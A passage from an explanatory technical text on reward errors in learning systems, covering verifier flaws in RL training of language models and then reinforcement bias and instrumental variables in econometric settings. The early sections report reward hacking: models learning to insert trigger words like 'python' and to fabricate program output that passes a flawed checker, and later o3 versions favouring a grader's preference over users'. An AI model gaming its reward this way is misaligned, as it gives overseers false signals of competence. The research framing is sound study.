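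Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, so its odds are 0.25, and β is 0.5. With a perfect checker, the best policy is right 65% of the time. With J = 0.3, it is right only 31% of the time, and longer training won't improve that. El Mansouri and colleagues similarly prove that GRPO with a fixed penalty ends at a lower accuracy when trained on random errors than when trained on clean rewards, though still above its starting point. Rad and colleagues also find that the endpoint depends on J once their model includes the penalty.

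The penalty may not explain the whole loss. Gupta and Joshi point out that these experiments omitted clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

If the two error rates are known, (R − ρ+)/J has the correct average because it inverts the formula for E[R | C]. A correction based on this raised Qwen3-1.7B from 39.7% to 43.3%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss.

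### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some property of the answer other than its correctness. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase. A policy that is right 90% of the time and never uses the phrase scores 0.9. A policy that is right 30% of the time and always uses it scores 1, so the checker ranks the worse policy higher. More generally, a policy scores p + (1 − p)m, where p is the share of its answers that are right and m is the share of its wrong answers that contain the phrase. The weaker policy outscores the stronger one once its m exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

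This problem can't be detected from J before training. If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the phrase at that point, ρ+ is 0.01 and J is 0.99. As with the robot that rang the doorbell, the action causes the error, and the learner can choose that action more often.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built such flaws into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums of three to six decimal numbers, then measured true accuracy on 500 new sums.

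| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy (%) | OLMo3-7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
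| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two keywords had different effects because the models associated them with different ways of answering. With "Certainly", a model added the word at the start and mostly still did the sum properly. Soon nearly every answer passed, which left no difference in reward within a group for the model to learn from. The keyword "python" led a model to write something that looked like a program and then make up the program's output. Training rewarded these answers, and they replaced the working that had led to correct ones.

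To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. They recorded how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than others. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and correlated with worse ones. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt, and accuracy fell to about 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% of answers and correlated with worse ones to about the same degree. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" was common and correlated with better answers, so accuracy levelled off at 68%.

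An error that occurs only some of the time is less dangerous. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was close to normal. A wrong answer containing the keyword then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1, so a model would earn more by trying to answer correctly once it was accurate enough. This only partly explains the result, because both models started at about 20% accuracy, when using the keyword would still have earned more on average.

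False negatives did much less damage. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative and still be rewarded for correct answers, but it will learn nothing about a subject if the checker rejects every answer on that subject.

These were deliberate flaws in a simple arithmetic task, and real checkers may have several flaws at once. Even so, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their wider survey that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

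### Wrong reference answers

An answer checker can work perfectly and still give the wrong reward if its reference answer is wrong. It then rejects every correct answer, so ρ− = 1 and J = −ρ+ for that question. The harm depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer that the checker accepts.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, using the model's own wrong answers as reference answers. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, and about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. An earlier study had found a much smaller loss with similar data, but Zhu and Kang showed that at least 16% of that study's supposedly wrong reference answers were correct.

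Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang object to modeling real errors as random flips, because a fixed rule with a wrong reference answer makes the same mistake every time. Correction methods that assume random errors helped little in their tests.

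Wrong reference answers harm some models more than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with each model's most common mistake. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

### Why a checker's error rate changes during training

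A false-positive rate depends on both the checker and the policy, because it is an average over the wrong answers that the policy produces. Training can therefore change the rate even though the checker stays the same. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. By contrast, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

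A checker that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still lead to lower final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on either side of the correct answer and restricted it to one side. The restricted checker made fewer errors at first, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo, apparently because training pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

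Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If its false-negative rate had been 0.2 with both models, J would have fallen from 0.48 to −0.03. This comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, but a model that improves in training could cause the same shift.

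When Plesner and colleagues used a small model to judge Qwen3 8B's programs during training, the judge's rewards kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell. With a larger judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the tests. They did only one run with each judge, so the comparison doesn't establish what the small judge got wrong. Models may also become more responsive to a grader's preferences as training goes on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) told versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more.

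Some errors in real checkers have limited effects. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues for measuring such errors task by task, because they persist on particular tasks rather than occurring at random.

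Anyone using a checker therefore needs to measure its errors on the model's own answers, both early and late in training, by comparing the observed reward with an accurate check on a sample of those answers. Some errors are easy to find without human judges. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a reference answer in an equivalent form, so any rejection is a false negative, or changes the answer's meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive. These tests can reveal problems with notation, but they don't show which habits a model will pick up in training.

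An accurate checker can also supply the reward occasionally. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at one step in ten, models that would have levelled off mostly kept improving. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

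## Calculating how retraining amplifies a reward error

Many systems learn repeatedly from data that their own earlier policies produced. For example, a firm sets a policy, collects some months of results, re-estimates its model and adjusts the policy. If the observed reward is biased, this cycle can add reinforcement bias to the original error. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021) compares the effect to the multiplier in macroeconomics, where extra spending raises incomes, which leads to more spending.

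### From one estimate to the next

We can work through their example using the delivery platform. As before, the intended reward for S users and a bonus of strength A is θ\*SA − ½A², where θ\* measures how effective bonuses are. The best bonus is θ\*S, and inflated ratings add βA² to the observed reward on average. For now, suppose the bonus does not affect future user numbers.

An analyst knows the cost term ½A² but not the rating error. She adds ½A² back to the observed reward and regresses the result on SA to estimate θ\*. If the platform has always paid A = θS, then A² equals θSA, and

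R + ½A² = θ\*SA + βA² + noise = (θ\* + βθ)SA + noise

so her estimate is θ\* + βθ. Apart from the noise the line fits perfectly, and nothing in this batch of data looks wrong.

The platform then adopts the estimate as its new policy, collects more data and asks her to estimate again. With θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.3, and starting from the best policy, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Policy in use, θ | New estimate, θ\* + βθ | Bias |
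|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.3250 | 0.0750 |
| 2 | 0.3250 | 0.3475 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.3475 | 0.3543 | 0.1043 |
| 4 | 0.3543 | 0.3563 | 0.1063 |
| Limit | 0.3571 | 0.3571 | 0.1071 |

The process stops when the estimate equals the policy that generated the data. Solving θ = θ\* + βθ gives θ = θ\*/(1 − β), or 0.3571 here. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this limit by β, so the estimates converge whenever β is between −1 and 1. If β is 1 or more, they grow without limit. The final bias is 0.1071. Ordinary endogeneity accounts for 0.075 of this, the bias the analyst would have found at the best policy, and reinforcement bias adds the other 0.032.

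The drift in the estimate between rounds is a sign of the error. If θ\* is a fixed property of the market, its estimate shouldn't rise just because the platform changed its bonuses. The policy rose by 0.075 between the first two rounds and the estimate rose by 0.0225, a ratio of 0.3, which is β. An analyst who noticed this could subtract 0.3 × 0.25 from her first estimate and recover the true 0.25, but only because she knew the real cost of bonuses and the form of the error.

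### When retraining reduces the bias

Retraining can also reduce the bias. If the platform overstates the cost of bonuses so that β is −0.3, the first estimate is 0.175 and the limit is about 0.192. The bias shrinks from −0.075 to −0.058 because a smaller bonus also produces a smaller error.

Retraining can reduce the bias when the error depends only on the number of users. If the error is bS² and the policy is A = kS, the estimate is θ\* + b/k. In the earlier example, θ\* and k were both 0.25 and b was 0.05, so the estimate was 0.45. Repeated updating changes it to 0.361, then 0.388, and finally about 0.381. The bias falls from 0.20 to 0.13 because the larger bonus increases SA while the error stays the same, so the estimate includes less error per unit of SA. If the error is negative, the bias grows instead, from −0.04 to −0.05 when b = −0.01.

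This complicates the example Li and colleagues use to introduce reinforcement bias. A marketing manager cannot see consumer sentiment, which raises both the number of visitors to a website and its sales. So she overestimates the effect of advertising, spends more, and estimates again from the new data. They say this cycle can amplify the original bias. In the simple model above, where spending is proportional to visitors and does not affect sentiment, the cycle would partly correct the bias. Whether retraining amplifies an error therefore depends on both the error's sign and how the error responds to the new policy.

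### Actions that affect future states

The platform has another reason to pay bonuses if they also attract riders, and so future users. Li and colleagues calculated that this increases the bias at β = 0.5 from 0.2500 to 0.3620. A likely reason is that overestimating θ\* also overstates what each future user is worth, which justifies a still larger bonus and inflates the ratings further.

The cycle requires a learner whose estimates influence the data it collects. Li and colleagues analyse Q-learning with data from a fixed behaviour policy, so any bias in its estimates can't affect later data. But many Q-learning implementations update the behaviour policy as they learn. So do actor-critic algorithms, which maintain both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of its Q-function (the critic). The critic's errors change the actor's policy, and the policy determines which states and actions the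 critic learns from next.

Evidence of reinforcement bias outside such models is thin. Li and colleagues looked for it in 5,666 share repurchases by 1,195 firms between 1996 and 2020. The firms bought back an average of 1.5% of their market value, while the estimated optimum averaged 3.4%. Li and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reinforcement bias, but it could also arise because firms were short of cash, had other aims, or never learned from past repurchases, or because the estimated optimum is wrong. Firms that had announced more repurchases were closer to the estimated optimum, although the regressions explained only 1–2% of the variation in the gap. A learning cycle with a biased reward would bring firms closer to the biased limit as they gained experience, and that limit may or may not be closer to the optimum than where they started.

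### What the bias costs

A biased estimate matters because of the reward it loses. Li and colleagues' example gives the bias in the estimate, and the cost follows from the same model by a short calculation that is not in their paper. If bonuses don't affect future users, a policy A = kS earns an average intended reward of

(θ\*k − ½k²) E[S²]

The best policy, k = θ\*, earns ½θ\*² E[S²]. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by the second gives the share of the optimum that the platform loses:

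lost share = (k/θ\* − 1)²

After a single estimate made at the best policy, k is θ\*(1 + β) and the lost share is β². After repeated retraining, the lost share is (β/(1 − β))². For β = 0.3, the loss rises from 9% to about 18%. For β = 0.5, it rises from 25% to 100%, because the platform ends up paying twice the best bonus and the extra cost cancels everything the bonuses earn. For β between 0.5 and 1, the estimates still converge, but to a policy that is worse than paying no bonus.

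The squared term also means that small errors reduce the reward only slightly. With β = 0.1, the final estimate is 11% too high, but the platform loses only 1.2% of the attainable reward.

### Maximising the wrong reward without any estimation error

The analyst's model doesn't account for the rating error, so she wrongly attributes it to θ\*. A more flexible learner would avoid this mistake but end up with a worse policy.

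Suppose the learner tries many different bonuses at each number of users, and fits separate coefficients for SA and A². With enough data it finds

average observed reward = θ\*SA − (½ − β)A²

This describes the observed reward exactly. For β below 0.5, the bonus that maximises it is θ\*S/(1 − 2β). With β = 0.3, that is 0.625S, or 2.5 times the best bonus. The lost share is 1.5² = 2.25, so the platform loses 225% of the optimum.

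The table compares the four policies at β = 0.3, with rewards scaled so that the best possible intended reward is 100.

| Policy | Bonus per user, k | Average observed reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.250 | 160 | 100 |
| After one biased estimate | 0.325 | 192 | 91 |
| After repeated retraining | 0.357 | 204 | 82 |
| Maximum of the observed reward | 0.625 | 250 | −125 |

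The analyst's mistaken model does less harm than the flexible learner because it still contains the true cost of bonuses. The flexible learner estimates that cost from the data, and its estimate is too low. It reaches the break-even point, where the intended reward is zero, at β = 0.25, whereas repeated retraining reaches it at β = 0.5. In general, retraining needs an error twice as large to arrive at the same policy. For β of 0.5 or more, the flexible learner has no best bonus, because a larger bonus always has a higher estimated reward.

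A learner that keeps updating on a biased reward can fail in two ways. A misspecified model and its own policy can reinforce each other, or the learner can accurately optimise a reward that nobody wanted. Better estimation can fix the first problem, but here it leads directly to the second unless someone measures the rating error or the true cost separately.

### Beliefs that select their own evidence

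In the delivery example, the platform gets an informative reward whatever bonus it pays. A different kind of feedback arises when the learner sees evidence about an option only after choosing it. *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, by Li, Luo and Zhang, studies this in contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the learner observes some facts about the case and then picks one of several options, or arms. For example, a website might choose a banner for each visitor. Suppose high consumer sentiment makes people click more on any banner and also brings in older visitors. The visitor's age is then correlated with the error in the reward.

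Their simplest model has two arms and one observed fact, v. The safe arm has a known average reward of c, while the risky arm has an intended reward of αv, where α is unknown and positive. The best rule is to take the risky arm when v is above c/α. The learner estimates α by regressing rewards on v, but only the risky arm's rewards are informative, and it takes that arm only when v is above c/α̂, where α̂ is its current estimate. If the estimates settle down, they must satisfy

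α̂ = α + Cov[v, ε | v > c/α̂] / Var[v | v > c/α̂]

The estimate appears on both sides because it determines which cases enter the regression. A wrong estimate can therefore persist if the cases it selects produce the same estimate again. Li and colleagues define self-fulfilling bias as the difference between the total bias, α̂ − α, and the ordinary regression bias, Cov[v,ε]/Var[v]. If the average error is a linear function of v, as when v and ε are jointly normal, this ratio is the same for every cutoff and the self-fulfilling bias is zero.

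In Li and colleagues' example, c = 1, α = 15, and v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average error is a cubic function of v, running from about −14 at v = 0 to a peak of about 5 near v = 0.4, then back below zero. Substituting this function into the equation gives

α̂ = 17 − 80/α̂ + 100/α̂²

which has three solutions: 2, 5 and 10. Ordinary regression on all values of v would give 17, so the ordinary bias is +2. At the solution of 10, the self-fulfilling bias is −7, and at 2 it is −15.

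The middle solution is unstable, so retraining moves the estimate away from it. A learner that estimates α at 6 will collect data that give a new estimate of 6.4, while a starting estimate of 4 leads to 3.25. In 500 simulated runs in which the learner always took the arm that looked better, most estimates ended near 2 or 10.

The two estimates lead to very different losses. The right cutoff is v = 1/15, or about 0.067. With an estimate of 10, the learner uses a cutoff of 0.1 and makes the wrong choice in about 3% of cases. With an estimate of 2, it uses a cutoff of 0.5 and is wrong 43% of the time, losing about 19% of the best attainable intended reward. With the cutoff at 0.5, it never tries the risky arm at the middling values of v that would change its estimate.

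Li and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why similar firms keep using different practices for years, each with data that seem to support its own. Their example shows that this is possible but not that it is common. They chose the cubic's coefficients to produce the solutions 2, 5 and 10, and the same construction can produce any number of solutions at almost any values. The example also requires a very large error, with swings comparable to the whole range of the risky arm's intended reward.

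### How the error spreads to the choice of arm

If the learner picked arms at random, the choice of arm would be unrelated to the error, and v would be the only source of endogeneity. Once the choice depends on v, and v is correlated with the error, the choice is correlated with the error too. Li and colleagues call this endogeneity spillover. It shows up when both arms are written as one regression:

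R = c + αv·D − c·D + ε

where D is 1 if the learner takes the risky arm and 0 otherwise. With random choices, only v·D is endogenous. With choices based on v, D is endogenous as well, so an instrument that deals only with v is not enough.

They demonstrated this in a simulation with two arms, 20,000 steps and 1,000 repetitions. The true effect of the endogenous variable on the first arm's reward was 4. Least squares gave an average estimate of 4.68. Applying 2SLS to each arm's data separately gave 3.43, so the instrument changed the direction of the bias but did not remove it. None of the 95% confidence intervals from either method contained the true value. Algorithms that also account for the endogenous choice of arm came within 0.01 of the true value on average.

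### Bias without any reward error

Adaptive data collection can bias an average even when every reward is correct. Suppose an option pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner tries it once, stops if it gets 0, and tries once more if it gets 1. Its average is 0 half the time, ½ a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The expected average is therefore 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. The average is too low because the learner stops after a first reward of 0, when another try could only raise the average or leave it unchanged, but continues after a 1, when another try could lower it.

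*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for a family of bandit algorithms that includes UCB1. At each step t, UCB1 picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and √(2 log t / n), where n is the number of times it has already tried that arm. The second term favors arms it has tried less often. The arms' average rewards are biased downward, and the bias matters most when several arms are tied for best, because small random differences in reward then determine how often the algorithm picks each one.

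For two tied arms that each pay 0 or 1 with equal probability, their formula gives a bias of about 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 steps and 0.10 after a million. The bias shrinks very slowly relative to the standard error, but the standard error also shrinks, so the absolute bias falls from about 0.0008 to 0.00007. With normally distributed rewards of the same variance, a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly indicate that an arm's mean is below its true value about 5.5% of the time after a million steps. The main distortions cancel in a two-sided test.

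More data therefore removes this bias, whereas reinforcement bias and self-fulfilling bias remain however long the learner runs. More exploration also reduces it, but Wang and colleagues show that when at least one arm is worse than the rest, halving the bias relative to the standard error requires losing roughly four times as much reward during learning.

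## Finding an instrument and testing its logic

In the bonus example, the coin had to correct only one number, the effect of the bonus on a single evening's reward. An instrument for a sequential problem has to meet more conditions, because a Q-function has several weights and the learner fits them to an outcome that includes the value of the next state. Even an instrument that meets all these conditions can't correct an error that the action causes, unless the error comes from a part of the action that the instrument doesn't affect.

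### The conditions in a sequential problem

Write V(s) for the highest Q-value in state s, so that the learner's outcome is Y = R + γV(S′). If Q is the correct Q-function, then

Y − Q(S,A) = ε + γ ( V(S′) − E[V(S′) | S,A] )

The first term is the reward error. The second is random variation in the next state, which can be better or worse than average for that state and action. An instrumental-variable method looks for weights that leave the whole difference unrelated to the instruments Z. It finds the correct weights if neither term is related to Z and no other weights leave the difference unrelated to Z. Li and colleagues therefore require relevance, no correlation with the reward error, enough instruments for the features, and transition irrelevance.

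Relevance fails if the dispatchers ignore the platform's evening coin toss. The coin is still random, but Cov(Z,A) is zero, so the estimate is a ratio of two chance correlations.

Now suppose the dispatchers follow the coin, but on busy evenings they toss it again if it lands tails. Heads then comes up on three-quarters of busy evenings and half of quiet ones, so the coin is correlated with the reward error. In the bonus example, the extra toss raises the estimate from the true value of 2 to about 2.7.

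The third condition is easy to get wrong, because counting the instruments is not enough. For the delivery platform, Li and colleagues use six features: 1, S, A, SA, S² and A². The three without A can serve as their own instruments, provided that the number of users is unrelated to the reward error. The other three need help. A coin seems to supply it, because Z, SZ and S²Z make three more instruments. But suppose the bonus is kS after tails and kS + 1 after heads, and the reward is w₁A + w₂SA + w₃A². At S users, heads changes the average reward by

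(w₁ + w₃) + (w₂ + 2kw₃)S

This is a straight line in S, so the data give only two numbers, its height and slope, which can't determine three unknown weights. Li and colleagues rule out this case by requiring a first stage of full rank, meaning that the instruments must move the features in as many independent ways as there are features. A random shock of −1, 0 or 1 would work, because its square varies too.

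Transition irrelevance fails if the platform announces the result of the coin flip. Suppose that after heads the platform sends all customers a message saying "riders earn extra tonight", and the message attracts new users worth 0.5 to the platform from the next day on. If γ = 0.9 and heads adds one unit of bonus, the estimated value of a unit of bonus is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 too high, even if the observed reward has no error.

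A secret, fair coin can also violate the condition as Li and colleagues write it. Suppose dispatchers add one unit of bonus for a busy evening and one for heads. An evening with exactly one extra unit was either quiet with heads or busy with tails, so anyone who knows the bonus can tell from the coin whether the evening was busy, and busy evenings may bring in more users. If a busy evening adds the same amount to the next state's value whatever the bonus, the coin is still uncorrelated with that amount and the estimate is correct. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary in this case, but it is useful as a reminder that hidden factors can affect the next state as well as the reward.

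### Why no instrument removes an error that the action causes

Suppose that

R = θA + bA + u

where θ is the action's effect on the intended reward, bA is an error that the action causes, and u is an error that shares a hidden cause with the action. Least squares gives

Cov(A,R) / Var(A) = θ + b + Cov(A,u) / Var(A)

An instrument that is unrelated to u gives

Cov(Z,R) / Cov(Z,A) = θ + b

If the true θ is 1, b is 0.5 and the confounding term is 0.3, least squares estimates θ as 1.8. Using the instrument removes the confounding term but not b, so the estimate is 1.5.

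Looking for a better instrument won't help. The full reward error is ε = bA + u, so Cov(Z,ε) = b Cov(Z,A). Unless b is zero, any instrument that meets the relevance condition by moving the action is also correlated with the error, which violates exclusion.

Li and colleagues' motivating example has this problem. Inflated ratings add βA² to the observed reward, and if riders inflate their ratings in response to the whole incentive, no instrument that works through the incentive is valid.

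An instrument can also increase the bias, as a short calculation from their model shows. Suppose the platform pays θS plus a small random shock, equally likely to be positive or negative, and uses the shock as an instrument for SA. The analyst again knows the cost term ½A². Her estimate is θ\* + 2βθ, whereas least squares on the bonuses without shocks gave θ\* + βθ. With θ = θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the instrument gives 0.40 instead of 0.325, so the bias doubles. Least squares attributes the average gaming per unit of SA to the bonus. The instrument measures how much gaming an additional unit of bonus causes, which is twice the average when gaming grows with the square of the bonus.

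This instrument works correctly for the observed reward, but not for the intended one. If the platform keeps retraining with it, the estimate converges to θ\*/(1 − 2β) = 0.625, the same policy as the flexible learner that maximised the observed reward and lost 225% of the attainable intended reward.

### When the error comes from a separable part of the action

Suppose instead that the action has two parts, A = A₁ + A₂, and only the second causes an error:

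R = θA + 0.6A₂

The parts are independent with equal variance, θ is 1, and the analyst observes A₁. Half of the variance in A comes from A₂, so least squares gives 1 + 0.6/2 = 1.3. Using A₁ as the instrument gives

Cov(A₁,R) / Cov(A₁,A) = θ = 1

because A₁ moves the action without moving the error. Using A₂ would give 1.6.

A bonus might have this structure if one part were a flat payment per delivery and the other depended on customer ratings. Only the second part gives riders a reason to pester customers. But the calculation also assumes that a unit of either part has the same effect on the intended reward. If ratings-based pay also makes riders more polite, we can't use the flat payment to estimate the value of that politeness.

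Li and colleagues' simulation uses a separable error. The total bonus has a standard deviation of 0.4 around its usual level for the current number of users, and A₁ and A₂ each contribute half of the variance. The reward error is 0.8A₂² plus noise, and the learner observes A₁. This makes A₁ a valid source of instruments, but unlike the simulated riders, those in the motivating story respond to the whole bonus. The simulation therefore can't show that the method corrects for that kind of gaming.

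It also doesn't satisfy the condition that Li and colleagues state in their theory, which is E[εZ | S,A] = 0. Their list of instruments begins with the constant 1, so the condition includes E[ε | S,A] = 0. That would mean the observed reward was already unbiased and needed no instrument. In the simulation, the average error for a given state and action works out as

E[ε | S,A] = 0.2(A − m)² + 0.032

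where m is the usual bonus for that number of users. The error averages 0.032 at the usual bonus and 0.16 at a bonus 0.8 higher or lower.

The weaker condition Cov(ε,Z) = 0 does hold, because A₂ is independent of both S and A₁. The error still has an overall mean of 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, so even E[εZ] = 0 is not quite true. The learner adds this offset to the constant in its Q-function, which makes every value too high by 0.064/(1 − γ), or about 0.43 at γ = 0.85. Because the task never ends, the offset doesn't change the best policy. The correction therefore works in this simulation, but not because of the printed condition.

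The bias it corrects is fairly small. If only the immediate reward mattered, the best bonus would be 0.5S. An ordinary learner would choose 0.475S or 0.425S, depending on which of the simulation's two behaviour policies produced its data.

### Randomising the action

The most reliable instrument is one that the designer creates. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) creates one for a shop that sets a price in each period after observing features such as the season or a product's colour. In the paper's model, demand falls linearly with price but depends on the features in a more complicated way. The seller wrongly assumes that both relationships are linear, so its demand forecast has an error wherever its model is wrong about the features. Because the seller uses the same features to set prices, the price is correlated with this error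 even though the seller has recorded everything relevant.

Their method adds a small random shock to the price that currently looks best. It estimates the effect of price by regressing demand on the shock alone, then fits the other coefficients to the remaining demand. The shock is computer-generated, so it is independent of the features and of anything else that affects demand. Randomly chosen response templates can serve a similar purpose for language models.

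Each shock costs money because it moves the price away from the best estimate. In this model, a shock of size δ around the best price reduces expected revenue by |b|δ², where b is the effect of price on demand. Nambiar and colleagues shrink the shocks in proportion to t^(−1/4), so by period 10,000 the shocks are a tenth their original size and cost a hundredth as much. The total loss grows with the square root of the number of periods, and Nambiar and colleagues prove that no pricing method can guarantee slower growth.

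An unnecessary instrument also makes estimation less efficient. In one set of simulations, Nambiar and colleagues made the effect of the features progressively closer to linear. In the most nearly linear version, ordinary regression on the full price earned more than their method because it estimated the coefficients more efficiently.

Randomisation doesn't guarantee exclusion either. Customers who notice that prices change at random may wait for a lower price, so today's random change would affect tomorrow's demand. In a sequential problem, the state would have to include what customers remember.

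### Recommendations that people can refuse

A platform that cannot impose an action can often recommend one at random. In *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) study a planner who recommends a treatment or no treatment to a series of people. People who choose the treatment might have done better anyway, so the random recommendation is used as an instrument for their choice.

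The instrument's strength depends on how many people follow it. Ngo and colleagues cite a job-training experiment in which 60% of the workers assigned to training took it, compared with about 2% of the control group. For groups of equal size, their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the gap between these two rates and to the square root of the number of people. If the gap had been 5.8 percentage points instead of 58, the same bound would have required a hundred times as many workers.

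Recommendations are useless as an instrument if nobody follows them, so Ngo and colleagues propose a way to get some people to comply at the start. The planner first lets people choose freely and keeps the results private. It then recommends the treatment to a small random share of later arrivals, and to everyone else only if the early results were overwhelmingly good. A sceptic who gets the recommendation can't tell whether it was random or based on the early results, and may follow it in case the evidence is strong.

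This works only if the random share is small enough. Suppose sceptics expect the treatment to have an effect of −0.05 and think there is a 10% chance that the early results will be good enough to trigger the general recommendation. The random share can then be as high as one-third, but if they expect an effect of −0.25, the limit is about 9%. The planner needs to know roughly what people believe, and people need to understand the scheme and calculate sensibly. Ngo and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations.

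Recommendations can also affect results directly, as the letter to physicians about flu vaccines might have done. When the same person returns, a recommendation can affect the next state even if it doesn't change today's action. For example, a rider who gets bad advice today may ignore good advice tomorrow. This additional problem doesn't arise in Ngo and colleagues' setting, where each person arrives only once.

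### Changing the rule that people respond to

People often adapt to the rule used to judge them, and changes in the rule can serve as instruments. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' college grades from their test scores and school grades. A privileged background may improve all three, so ordinary regression can exaggerate the effect of test scores on college grades. If the university randomly varies the weight it puts on test scores, applicants will put more or less effort into the tests for reasons unrelated to their backgrounds.

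Harris and colleagues tested this with partly artificial data in which school grades affected college grades but test scores did not. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra test points raised the college grade average by about 0.05. Two-stage least squares, with the changing rule as the instrument, converged to the true effects.

The instrument still works here because the applicants game an explanatory variable, not the outcome. If coaching raises test scores but teaches nothing useful, a rule that favours test scores will raise scores and leave college grades unchanged, so the instrument will correctly show no effect. But the delivery riders inflate the outcome itself, so using a change in their bonus rule as an instrument would give the wrong answer.

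The method also fails if people respond in ways the designer doesn't record. Harris and colleagues mention car insurance, where drivers may change unrecorded habits that affect their safety. The pricing rule then affects accidents through those habits as well as through the recorded features, which violates exclusion. Harris and colleagues assume that a student's background can't change in this way.

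A university's past rule changes are weaker instruments than random ones, because it may have made them in response to the applicants it was getting. The model also assumes that the university eventually observes every applicant's outcome, but in practice it sees college grades only for those it admits. *Strategic instrumental variable regression* (Harris, 2021), a shorter account, adds that users of the method should check whether people really know the rule and respond to it rationally.

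The changes can be small variations on a sensible rule, but small changes require a lot of data. Harris's error bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the changes and to the square root of the number of applicants, so halving the size of the changes requires sixteen times as many applicants to keep the same bound.

### Instruments that nobody designed

Existing data sometimes contain a usable instrument. Li and colleagues suggest using earlier states and actions, since last month's bonus may help predict this month's. If the random influences on users are independent from month to month, these lagged variables satisfy transition irrelevance. Older values are weaker predictors, and adding many of them can bias the estimate.

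Relevance poses a more basic difficulty. Suppose the platform pays kS plus fresh random noise each month. Past data can then predict this month's bonus only by predicting this month's number of users, so the fitted bonus is exactly k times the fitted number of users. The second stage can't separate their effects, however many months the analyst includes. Lagged actions can help only if the bonus also depends directly on its own past values, for instance because contracts fix part of it for several months.

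The reward error may also persist. Suppose half of the variance in bonuses comes from such contracts and half from hidden demand, which adds to the observed reward one for one. Least squares then overstates the effect of a unit of bonus by 0.5. With last month's bonus as the instrument, the bias is

ρᵤ / (ρᵤ + ρ_c)

where ρᵤ and ρ_c are the month-to-month correlations of hidden demand and the contract part. If demand is independent each month, the bias disappears. If the two parts are equally persistent, it stays at 0.5, and with correlations of 0.8 for demand and 0.2 for contracts it rises to 0.8.

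An instrument can also come from decisions made elsewhere. Nambiar and colleagues had data from a chain of department stores, where ordinary regression suggested that price barely affected sales, or even that higher prices increased them, probably in part because better products cost more and also sold better. As an instrument for an item's price, they used the average price of items sold in other districts that week, since the chain tended to mark down many items together. Across four groups of products, the estimated effect of price ranged from −0.022 to 0.028 with ordinary regression and from −0.383 to −0.278 with the instrument.

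The new estimates are more plausible, but their confidence intervals are roughly 5 to 30 times as wide. They also depend on the assumption that averaging over many items removes anything that affects demand for a particular item. A change in fashion that reduced demand everywhere and led the whole chain to cut prices would violate this assumption. Nambiar and colleagues included the month, holidays and the time since an item went on sale in their model, which removes only some of this risk.

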